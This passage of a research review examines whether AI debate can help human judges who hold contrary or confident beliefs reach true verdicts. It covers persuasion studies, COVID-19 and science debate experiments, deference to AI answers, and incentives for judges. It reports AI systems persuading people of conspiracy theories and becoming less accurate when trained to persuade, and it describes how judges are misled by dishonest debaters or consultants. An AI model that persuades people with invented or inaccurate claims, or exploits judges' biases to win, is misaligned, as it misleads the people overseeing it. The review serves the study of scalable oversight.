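| Outcome-relevant | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.43) | −0.26 (−0.39 to −0.14) |
| Value-relevant | −0.28 (−0.42 to −0.14) | −0.58 (−0.71 to −0.45) |
| Impression-relevant | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.02) | −0.17 (−0.44 to 0.11) |

People with a practical stake were harder to persuade with weak arguments and easier to persuade with strong ones, which is how judges need to respond for debate to work. People whose values were at stake resisted both kinds of argument, but they resisted strong ones about half as much. So switching from weak to strong arguments increased persuasion by 0.30 standard deviations more among them than among people who cared less.

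Johnson and Eagly found that the gap in persuasion between resistant and fair people narrowed as the arguments got better, whereas the odds model with a fixed exponent predicts that it would widen. The exponent may rise with the quality of the argument, since Kunda's theory implies that people give way when they run out of objections. If so, a very good rebuttal could persuade resistant judges who would reject a fairly good one.

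The evidence that stronger arguments move resistant people more is thin. The strong and weak arguments about values came from different studies, which also differed in other ways, and the arguments were close in strength, averaging 9.1 and 7.9 on a 15-point scale. Also, a narrower gap between ratings of an opinion does not necessarily mean a narrower gap in odds.

When messages were equally strong, people whose values were at stake resisted longer ones more, by about 0.05 standard deviations for every additional 100 words. If the same is true of debates, an honest debater facing such a judge should make only a few good points.

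### Whether values are the cause

Ten of the fifteen value studies sorted people by their own answers, for example by how many positions on an issue they found unacceptable. People who care deeply about an issue usually know more about it, feel surer of their opinion and have counterarguments ready, any of which could make them hard to persuade.

In their 1990 reply, *Involvement and Persuasion: Tradition Versus Integration*, Petty and Cacioppo doubted that values create a separate kind of involvement. In their view, people who care about an issue, for whatever reason, think harder about it, and that thinking becomes biased when they also have more knowledge or a firmer opinion.

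Johnson and Eagly had already acknowledged part of the problem, that a meta-analysis cannot separate the effect of the stake from the effect of familiarity with the issue. The value studies mostly used public controversies that the participants knew well, while the outcome studies mostly used university policies that they had hardly thought about. Johnson and Eagly replied that the value studies had measured involvement in several ways, so a critic would need a separate alternative explanation for each.

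On either account, some judges will resist a good argument, but the accounts differ on how to recognize them. If Johnson and Eagly are right, they are the judges who see the question as a matter of principle. Petty and Cacioppo's account suggests that such a judge might still be open to argument if they know little about the topic.

*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation that Eagly supervised, supports the view that knowledge matters. In two experiments, a practical stake made people distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments only if they knew little about the topic. The first experiment relied on people's own descriptions of their knowledge, and the second varied their knowledge experimentally. The encouraging result from the exam study may therefore apply mainly to people who are still forming an opinion. Similarly,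 in a 1988 study that Johnson and Eagly included, a practical stake did not make students easier to persuade with strong arguments about essay exams, which they knew from experience. Johnson and Eagly suggest that this experience may have outweighed arguments that the students admitted were strong.

The good news also came mostly from one group of researchers. When Johnson and Eagly separated the outcome studies by Petty, Cacioppo and others connected with Ohio State University from the rest, the results looked like this:

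| Researchers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio State group | 0.56 | −0.58 |
| Others | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Neither of the averages from the other researchers clearly differs from zero. Johnson and Eagly could not explain why the two groups' results differed. The gap in strength between strong and weak arguments was about the same in both groups' studies, but the Ohio State group may have made the stakes feel more real, or may have been less willing than others to publish weak results. The studies also had little variety, as 11 of the 20 used the same proposal for a comprehensive exam.

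People who expected an audience moved slightly less than others, regardless of how good the arguments were. Johnson and Eagly think these people were keeping to a moderate position that they could defend to anyone. In one experiment, this caution disappeared when the researchers cancelled the expected discussion, so it may affect what people say more than what they believe. A debate judge who has to defend the verdict to strangers might hold back in the same way.

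Researchers who run debates could measure these kinds of involvement in their judges. Cho and Boster (2005), in *Development and Validation of Value-, Outcome-, and Impression-Relevant Involvement Scales*, wrote questions to measure each kind and tested them on 283 students, with topics that ranged from abortion to toothpaste. The answers distinguished the three kinds. People who scored high on outcome-relevant involvement were the most inclined to look for information, which would be useful in a judge.

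### What these experiments call a strong argument

In the odds model, a strong argument is one that should change a fair judge's mind a lot. Most persuasion experiments instead define strength by how people react to an argument. Petty and colleagues first tested a pool of arguments on other students and asked what thoughts they prompted. They labelled arguments strong if they prompted mostly favourable thoughts and weak if they prompted mostly counterarguments. The claim about test scores at other universities counted as strong because students found it convincing, whether or not it was true.

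When researchers define an argument's strength by people's thoughts about it, the main finding becomes partly true by definition. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes an objection by Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasion. If people think carefully about a strong argument and it fails to persuade them, researchers who use this definition would conclude that the argument was not strong after all, or that people had not really thought about it, so no result could count against the theory.

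The experiments still have some value despite this objection, because the researchers tested the arguments on one group and used them on another, and they could not have known in advance that students without a stake would hardly notice the difference. But the definition causes particular trouble for debate. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who trust a household remedy respond to strong arguments against it, and tries out some arguments on people from the same town. If most of the town trusts the remedy, the good argument that most colds clear up within a week or two anyway will prompt counterarguments, and the researcher will label it weak. A moving story about a child who took the remedy and got worse might be labeled strong. The experiment could then show that believers respond to "strong" arguments without showing that they respond to good ones.

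Johnson and Eagly used a somewhat better measure. They had 182 students read summaries of the arguments and rate how hard each would be to refute, telling them to disregard their own opinions and judge each argument separately. This is closer to what a debate judge should do, but the ratings were still impressions, made without an opponent trying to refute the arguments.

To study debate, experimenters would need to set an argument's quality without asking anyone how convincing it is. They could vary the size of a trial, the reliability of a witness or how many steps of a proof the judge can check. Few studies in this tradition did anything similar. The studies show that people with something at stake can tell arguments apart, but not whether they prefer the arguments that lead to the truth.

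### Whether opponents move as far as supporters

Other research compares people by which side they are on instead of how much they care. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock extends the argument of his work with Guess to a larger set of survey experiments. He finds that supporters and opponents of a policy who read evidence or arguments about it typically change their views in the same direction and by similar, usually small, amounts.

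This would be surprising if most people had an exponent well below 1. It does not directly contradict Johnson and Eagly, because the average over all opponents of a policy includes many who do not care much about it. A small group with strong feelings could resist without changing the average much.

Parallel movement also does not bring people to the same conclusion. Suppose supporters of a policy rate it 70 out of 100, opponents rate it 30, and an argument raises both ratings by 5 points. Everyone has responded to the argument, but the groups are still 40 points apart. If they were judges in a debate, none would have changed their verdict.

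In *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether party loyalty weakens the effect of arguments. They studied 4,531 American Democrats and Republicans, using 48 messages that contained arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants learned that their own party's leader, Joe Biden or Donald Trump, took the opposite position to the message. If loyalty makes people disregard arguments, the messages should have had less effect on these participants.

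The researchers found no sign of this. People moved towards the leader's position and towards the message's conclusion, and the two effects roughly added up. In the odds model, the leader's view acted as another argument on the opposite side and did not change the exponent. That is encouraging for responsiveness, but the leader's position often had a larger effect than the message, so a judge who gives the honest debater's argument its usual weight can still reach the wrong verdict when a trusted politician supports the other side.

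Like the experiments on corrections, most of these experiments compare a message with no message, so they do not test whether better arguments persuade opponents more than weaker ones.

### AI conversations with committed believers

Unlike a short written message, a conversation can address a person's own reasons for believing something. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested such conversations on people whom many psychologists had considered almost immune to evidence. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain what they found convincing about it. The participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The model tried to talk some of them out of the theory by answering the evidence they had given, and discussed an unrelated subject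 with the rest.

The conversations about the theory lowered belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. The effect also appeared among people who said the theory was important to how they saw the world. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of 128 claims by the model and rated all but one true.

In a later paper, *Just the Facts* (2025), the same researchers looked for the cause by changing the model's instructions. The effect survived most of the changes but largely disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence. Another 2025 study found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on a special trust in machines. These experiments are the best evidence so far that committed believers respond to what an argument contains.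 The change in belief also lasted much longer than the fact-check effects that faded within two weeks.

The size of the change is less encouraging for debate. Someone who starts at 80 and drops by a fifth ends at 64, and would still vote for the conspiracy theory. About a quarter of the participants who believed a theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale. That is a strong result for persuasion, but if all the believers had been debate judges, the honest side would have lost most of the verdicts.

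In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and others had people talk with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model raised belief in the theory when arguing for it about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy but left it able to argue against one. Facts may be what persuades people in these conversations, but listeners can't always tell real facts from invented ones. The truth then has an advantage only if something stops the model from making things up, which in a debate is the opponent's job.

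### Persuasive AI and accuracy

In the largest study of how training a model to be persuasive affects its accuracy, the training made models less factual, though the opposite might be expected if facts persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

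Larger models and personalized messages made less difference than many people had feared. Training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Both methods worked by getting the model to give more information, which agrees with the results on conspiracy theories. But they also made the models' claims less accurate.

This does not prove that the false claims persuaded people. A model under pressure to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and include doubtful ones, so the lower accuracy could be a side effect. Either way, listeners did not discount the model's claims enough to account for its errors. They were in the position of a judge in consultancy, and the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' study also became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

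*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by a team that again includes Hackenburg, compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. In text conversations about social and political issues, AI was more persuasive than the champions, whereas earlier systems could not match professional debaters. In another test, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

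A debater with this ability could present the truth to a reluctant judge better than any human advocate has. But the dishonest debater would have the same ability, and none of these studies measures what happens when two such debaters compete. Participants could object, but they had to come up with objections without the help a dishonest debater would give a judge.

In a rough calculation that treats the ratings as probabilities, a believer who drops from 80% to 64% has multiplied the odds that the conspiracy theory is false by 2.25. An opponent whose arguments multiplied the odds that it is true by 2.25 would cancel the whole effect, and stronger arguments would leave the believer more convinced than at the start. The honest debater would do better if it could show that the opponent's evidence was invented, because someone arguing for a conspiracy theory may have little else to offer.

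## Debate experiments with judges who hold contrary beliefs

A conversation with one persuasive AI system shows how far believers will move when nobody defends their side, whereas in a debate one debater defends it. Two research teams have tested AI debates on people who had already taken a side, and a third has tested people who knew which answer an AI system preferred.

All three teams knew the right answers, so they could distinguish between beneficial switches (from the wrong answer to the right one) and harmful switches (from right to wrong). A resistant judge makes few switches of either kind. For debate to work, beneficial switches must be common enough, and harmful ones rare enough, that the honest debater wins most of the time.

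### Mainstream and sceptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as their subject because people hold strong beliefs about it and scientists have established facts about it. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

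The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, which experts had labelled true or false by checking them against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19. The researchers gave each judge claims related to the survey questions the judge had answered.

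Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. After the third round, the judge answered again. The debaters could cite online sources, including misinformation that supported the false side. The judges could not read these sources, so they had less evidence than the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment, who saw certified quotations. GPT-4o was also the adviser in the consultancies.

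The table shows how often judges were right before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate made both groups about 7 points more accurate, so the sceptics gained as much from it as the mainstream judges did.

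Rahman and colleagues put more emphasis on the comparison with consultancy. Mainstream judges were right 15.2 points more often after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance (the main text gives a p-value of 0.2, although a caption presents the difference as statistically significant). The gap between the groups comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate, so it doesn't show that debate helps mainstream judges more. About half of the 15.2 points is accuracy that mainstream judges lost under consultancy. The difference between the groups was also not statistically significant in a model that allowed for the same person judging several claims.

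Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers did not assign judges to debate or consultancy at random. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 were about as accurate before the debates as the full group had been before the consultancies, so they probably did not know much more about the subject. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had already practised on an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. These differences may explain some of debate's advantage over consultancy. The 7-point gains do not depend on the comparison, though less careful judges might have gained less.

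### Whether the judges resisted or gave way

Rahman and colleagues write that in consultancy, disagreement with a judge's first answer "frequently triggers resistance", but their figures suggest that judges usually yielded.

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed a judge who was wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Opposed a judge who was right | 140 | 50.7% |
| Agreed with a judge who was wrong | 90 | 18.9% |
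| Agreed with a judge who was right | 135 | 10.4% |

Consultants who argued against the judge's initial answer changed it in about 60% of sessions. Accuracy among these judges fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, because most of them had started out right and half of those gave in to a consultant who was wrong. Mainstream judges gave in to a wrong consultant 60.5% of the time and sceptics 39.1%. The main problem in these sessions was that judges changed their answers too easily. Some mistaken judges who kept their answer against a correct consultant may have been resisting, but others may have heard a weak argument.

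The published percentages also imply that judges who began wrong switched in about 45% of debates, and judges who began right in about 15%. In consultancy as a whole, the figures were 46% and 31%. Debate therefore corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did, but judges who began right abandoned their answer about half as often.

The effect of the second debater is clearer if we leave out the consultants who agreed with the judge. Mistaken judges who heard only the case for the truth switched 75% of the time, but only 45% of the time when a dishonest debater also defended their original answer. This fits the earlier concern that an ally in the debate makes it easier for a judge to keep a false belief. The second debater had an even larger effect on judges who were right. A wrong consultant persuaded 51% of them to switch, while a dishonest debater facing an honest opponent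 persuaded only 15%. The selection of the debate judges makes these comparisons rough, but they are consistent with Irving and colleagues' central claim that refuting a lie is easier than lying.

The sceptics did not resist correction more than mainstream judges did. By the same calculation, they switched in 46% of the debates they began with the wrong answer, compared with 43% for mainstream judges. The two groups' confidence also moved towards the truth by similar amounts.

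However, the claims may not have threatened what the sceptics believed. Before the debates, sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and mainstream judges 64.2%, so sceptics were only slightly more likely to get a claim wrong. Some claims had little to do with what divides the two groups, such as whether men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, or whether flight helped bats evolve protection against viruses. A sceptic can also accept that surgical masks work better than cloth ones and still believe the virus was man-made. The experiment shows that people with sceptical views will change their minds about particular claims on a controversial subject, but not that they would give up the views that made them sceptics.

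### Judges who were confident and wrong

A judge's initial confidence measures more directly how firmly they held the answer under debate. Rahman and colleagues divided the judges' first answers into three levels of confidence. The table gives the switching rates from their paper, along with numbers of debates and values of *d*′ (explained below) calculated from the published percentages.

| Initial confidence | Debates | Beneficial switches | Harmful switches | *d*′ |
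|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 40) | 60 | 61.5% | 11.8% | 1.5 |
| Moderate (40 to 70) | 159 | 50.0% | 20.2% | 0.8 |
| Strong (70 to 100) | 229 | 33.3% | 13.1% | 0.7 |

Confident judges who were wrong switched only about half as often as unsure ones. This alone does not prove that they resisted the argument, because in the odds model a fair judge with a strong prior also needs more evidence to change sides. But both a strong prior and resistance should protect right answers too, and the confident judges made no fewer switches from right answers to wrong ones than the unsure judges did.

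Psychologists use *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime") to separate a person's ability to tell two situations apart from their general readiness to respond. The measure comes from research on how people detect faint signals. Here it measures how well judges distinguish debates in which they should switch from debates in which they should not:

*d*′ = *z*(beneficial switching rate) − *z*(harmful switching rate),

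where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion *p* of the curve below it. A judge who switches equally often whether right or wrong has a *d*′ of 0. If a judge merely becomes more reluctant to switch, both rates fall and *d*′ stays the same.

The unsure judges had a *d*′ of 1.48, from *z*(0.615) = 0.29 and *z*(0.118) = −1.19. The confident judges had a *d*′ of 0.69, from *z* values of −0.43 and −1.12. If the confident judges had been equally discerning and only more reluctant, their beneficial rate of 33% would have gone with a harmful rate of about 3%, instead of the observed 13%.

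The numbers are too small to establish that confident people are worse at recognising the better argument. Only 26 of the unsure judgments began wrong, and only four of the other 34 ended in a harmful switch. Four more harmful switches would have lowered the unsure judges' *d*′ to about 1.0. Judges with moderate confidence make a better comparison because they took part in more debates. The confident judges switched less often than they did in both directions and had nearly the same *d*′. This looks like ordinary reluctance to switch, which could come from a strong prior or from mild resistance.

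Even a real drop in *d*′ could have a cause other than motivated resistance. People may be confidently wrong mostly about claims for which the false side has good arguments, and debates about those claims would mislead any judge. Confidence also does not measure motive, because someone can be sure of a fact they do not care about, or unsure of something they badly want to be true.

The same calculation gives a *d*′ between 0.3 and 0.4 for consultancy at every level of confidence. Even the confident judges were therefore more discerning in debates, though the researchers' selection of debate judges may have contributed to this.

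### Mistaken beliefs about unfamiliar science

In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested 507 people in addition to the panels of AI judges described earlier. In the parts of the study with a single human judge, each person took part in only one debate or consultancy, so nobody had experience from an earlier session. The researchers also assessed whether each person held a mistaken belief that made the wrong answer more likely.

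The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft. They first asked about a broad belief, such as whether humans have built aircraft that reliably reach the speed of sound. They then asked a narrower question, which in the aircraft example was about American policy in the 1970s. One answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The other was that it paid for early research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second answer, which is wrong.

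The participants then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the narrower question again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. A separate group of 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The table divides the debate judges by their broad belief. The numbers of switches are calculated from the published percentages.

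| Broad belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Beneficial switches | Harmful switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 of 18 | 2 of 29 |
| Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 of 36 | 2 of 9 |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |

In this experiment, the broad belief strongly affected people's first answers, so the experiment tests debate against a contrary belief better than the COVID-19 study does. People with the mistaken broad belief were wrong far more often at first, but those who began wrong corrected themselves 36% of the time, compared with 33% for people who began wrong despite a correct broad belief. The contrary belief did not make the judges noticeably harder to persuade, though the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. The gain among people with the mistaken belief was not statistically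 significant by itself once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests.

Most people with the mistaken belief still chose the wrong answer after the debate. Thirteen switched to the right answer and two switched away from it, but the honest debater won only 20 of the 45 verdicts. Judges like these move toward the right answer, but not enough to give the honest side the majority of wins that training needs.

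The overall accuracy of 57.6% is also modest. If all 92 judges had guessed at random, they would have done at least this well about 9% of the time. The 19 beneficial switches, against 4 harmful ones, are better evidence that debate helped. These rates give a *d*′ of about 0.9, the same as for all of Rahman and colleagues' debates combined. The agreement is encouraging because the two teams used different subjects, debaters and judges.

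Some uncertainty remains about the questions. Carro and colleagues based the true statements on reliable sources but wrote the false ones themselves, and no experts in the relevant fields checked either set.

### Whether a correction spreads to related questions

A judge might accept the winning argument in one debate but keep the belief that caused the error. To test this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy in the 1970s might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

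People who answered a new question were right 58.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as people who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over. The evidence is weak, because 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing. The comparison between the groups was also imprecise, since the data were compatible with accuracy being anywhere from 13 points lower to 15 points higher on the new question than on the original one.

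Among people with the mistaken broad belief, 31.3% answered their first question correctly and 47.9% answered the new question correctly. The debate may have weakened the underlying belief, or the new question may have been easier. The researchers could settle this by giving the new question to a group who had read no debate.

### Confidence after a debate

A judge's confidence is useful to a training system only if it reflects how likely the judge is to be right. Under consultancy, it did not do so in either study. Among Carro and colleagues' participants, consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without improving accuracy. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and also raised accuracy.

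Rahman and colleagues measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turns out to be true. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. These scores treat the confidence ratings as probabilities, which is doubtful. A judge who answers "true" with a confidence of 20 is probably unsure, rather than 80% sure that the claim is false.

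Carro and colleagues also found that confident verdicts were more often right. In a larger sample, which included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% of all verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 74% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 75. Researchers could therefore give less weight to hesitant verdicts in training. People who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 points more from it than people who were more confident. This difference could be due to chance, though it is in the same direction as the COVID-19 results.

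### Judges who know which answer the AI prefers

Even people with no opinion about a question have a reason to favour an AI system's answer before they read any argument, if they know what the answer is and that the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested people in this position. They told participants that the system was usually, but not always, correct.

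In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They could question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half first read one AI-written argument for each answer, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others were right 69% of the time. Anyone who accepted GPT-3.5's original answers would have scored 75%.

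In a longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that reading the opposing arguments did make people defer less to the model. After talking to the model, people who had not read these arguments multiplied their odds on its answer by about 5 on average, compared with about 3 for people who had. Those who had read the arguments were also more accurate on questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. Such questions were rare, so the gain did not clearly improve overall accuracy.

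This kind of deference can occur without motivated reasoning, and it can even be rational. Someone who knows only that a source is right three times out of four should give its answer odds of 3 to 1. But deferring to the system misleads people when it is wrong, which is when they need to catch its mistakes.

The main experiment, which did not involve debate, shows how hard this trust is to correct. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list from GPT-4 of points to check. The list made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% in one group and 74% in the other. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

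Paying for correct answers did not clearly help either. Some of the freelancers could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, and they did about as well as those who could not. The researchers also changed this group's instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the money. Still, the result does not suggest that a stronger motive to be accurate would have overcome the participants' trust in the system.

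The results from Recchia and colleagues suggest that a single argument for each side is not enough to overcome a judge's trust in one answer. But the researchers did not test debates with several rounds, in which each side can answer the other, so the results provide little evidence about whether a full debate would.

### How widely judges can share a false belief

Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues varied the strength of the honest argument, so their results cannot give a value for the exponent in the odds model. The results can give a rough idea of how many judges could start out wrong before the honest side loses its advantage.

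Suppose that a share *w* of judges begin with the wrong answer, that mistaken judges make beneficial switches at a rate *b*, and that the others make harmful switches at a rate *h*. The honest side then wins a share of the verdicts equal to

*wb* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *h*).

The first term represents the judges the honest side wins over, and the second represents the judges it keeps. The honest side loses its majority when *w* exceeds (0.5 − *h*) / (1 − *h* − *b*). The table applies this formula to the rates from the two studies.

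| Debates | Honest side wins if the judge began wrong | Honest side wins if the judge began right | Share of judges who can begin wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, all judges | 45% | 85% | 87% |
| COVID-19 claims, confident judges | 33% | 87% | 69% |
| Unfamiliar science | 35% | 89% | 73% |

By this calculation, the honest side can win most verdicts even when a clear majority of judges start with a false belief. If 80% of judges began wrong and switched as often as Rahman and colleagues' judges did, the honest side would win about 53% of the verdicts, compared with 33% in the earlier calculation based on the average correction of scientific misinformation. But if 80% of judges were confident in the false belief, the honest side would win only about 44%, and training would reward the falsehood.

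These limits are probably optimistic. Most of Rahman and colleagues' judges began with the right answer, so the switching rates come mainly from claims the public does not generally get wrong. A falsehood that 80% of people believe may have better arguments on its side, and its defender can appeal to other widely held beliefs.

The debaters in both studies also did not know what their judges believed and had not been trained to win human verdicts. Trained debaters could also win for reasons unrelated to truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found with 369 judges that the way a side presented its case moved verdicts towards it by about 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was defending the truth.

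### What the judges had to lose

None of these researchers gave judges a stake in the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly because strong beliefs are most common on politically divisive subjects, which often lack an agreed right answer. Their participants therefore had little reason to care about the questions, such as whether exascale computers exist. Recchia and colleagues' participants trusted the AI system but lost nothing by concluding that it was wrong.

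The sceptics in the COVID-19 study come closest to judges with a motive to resist the better rebuttal. Someone who has refused a vaccine, or argued with relatives about masks, may not want to learn that the scientists were right. But Rahman and colleagues selected people for their beliefs and did not vary how much those people wanted the beliefs to be true. If sceptics had accepted corrections less often than mainstream judges, the study could not have shown whether motive or prior belief was the cause. The sceptics accepted corrections just as often, though the claims seldom challenged their main convictions.

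A debate about whether the vaccines were safe would have been a harder test, because sceptics who conceded the point would have had to give up one of the beliefs the researchers selected them for. If that personal stake made mistaken judges switch sides in 20% of debates instead of 45%, and correct judges in 5% instead of 15%, the honest side would lose its majority once 60% of judges started out wrong, compared with 87% in the COVID-19 debates.

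## Changes to the judges and the rules

In the COVID-19 debates, judges who were confidently wrong changed sides least often, and a judge with something to lose might switch even less often. People who run debates could respond by giving judges a reason to be accurate, combining several judges, using AI systems as judges, or writing rules that make a judge's mistakes less harmful.

### Paying judges to be right

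The simplest way to strengthen an accuracy motive is to pay judges for correct verdicts. Political scientists have tested such payments on factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by more than half. The gap shrank further when people could also earn a little for saying they did not know. *You Cannot Be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) found that payment also reduced partisan bias in answers about the economy.

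Participants received no new evidence with the money. Some had apparently been giving answers that flattered their party without believing them, while others had been guessing in their party's favour. Payment may also have made some participants think harder. These experiments show that people do not always believe their survey answers, but not that money changes sincere beliefs.

A newer experiment is closer to what a debate judge does, because people assessed claims they were given. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues paid people to tell true headlines from false ones. The payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other party.

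Training uses only the verdict, so a payment that changes what judges report is useful even if it leaves their beliefs alone. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a probability *p*, earns *m* for a correct verdict, and would give up an amount *s* to avoid voting for the unwelcome truth. The judge votes for the truth if

(2*p* − 1)*m* > *s*.

With *p* at 60% and a payment of $10, the left side is $2, so the payment overcomes any reluctance worth less than that. With *p* at 40%, the left side is negative, and a larger payment makes the judge more eager to vote for the falsehood. Paying judges therefore works when the rebuttal has already convinced them.

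Paying judges for correct verdicts might also change how they read the debate. Experimenters could test this, as with the charity donation, by telling some judges about the payment only after they have read the debate. The result from the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers is discouraging, since they did about as well with a bonus for accuracy as without one. Carro and colleagues' judges did improve, but the paper describes no bonus for correct verdicts. Their pay depended on the length of the task and the need for people to turn up on time.

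The main obstacle to paying judges for correct verdicts is that somebody has to know the right answer, and debate is meant for questions where nobody does. Organisers could mix in debates with known answers. If one debate in twenty has a known answer and pays $20 for a correct verdict, and judges can't tell which one it is, a correct verdict earns $1 on average. But questions with known answers are likely to be easier or more familiar, so judges may learn to recognise them. Paying judges for agreeing with each other wouldn't require a known answer, but it would reward a misconception that most of them share.

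### Asking judges to consider the opposite

In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the 1979 experiment on capital punishment to test whether new instructions alone could reduce bias. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no difference. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students no longer favoured the study that supported their side.

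Debate judges already hear both sides, but this also requires them to imagine that the same evidence had supported the opposite conclusion. A judge who trusts the household remedy and dismisses a trial because it had only 200 patients would have to ask whether 200 would have seemed enough if the trial had found that the remedy works.

The instruction can help even a judge with no motive to resist. In the earlier example, a judge was 90% sure that the remedy worked and thought a study had a 70% chance of being sound. When the study found the remedy useless, the judge reasonably lowered that chance to 46%, but still had to multiply the odds that the remedy is useless by about 3.5. A judge could easily make the mistake of lowering the chance to 46% first and then giving the finding only the weight that a study of that quality deserves. This uses the prior belief twice and multiplies the odds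 by only about 2.2, so the judge ends up 19% confident that the remedy is useless instead of 28%. In the odds model, the mistake amounts to an exponent of about 0.6.

A judge who considers the opposite result avoids this error. If the judge gives the study a 70% chance of being sound whichever way it came out, the judge's odds change by the full factor of 3.5. The instruction therefore corrects judges who have counted a prior belief twice, and it does the others no harm.

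The 1984 study that supports the instruction relied, like the 1979 one, on students' own accounts of how their attitudes had changed, and students who receive such an instruction can guess what the researchers hope to see. Experimenters could test it better in a debate by showing a second group of judges the same debate with one finding reversed, as Kahan and colleagues did when they swapped the column headings in their tables. If believers called the trial too small in one version and large enough in the other, the instruction would have failed, even if they said they had been fair.

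UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the weaknesses of human supervision, lists as an open question whether giving people more time to reflect still helps training when it means they can make fewer judgments.

### Letting several judges vote

Carro and colleagues formed panels from their human judges after the experiments. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then counted each group's answers as votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to more confident judges, the figures rose to 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the highest accuracy of any arrangement of human judges in the study.

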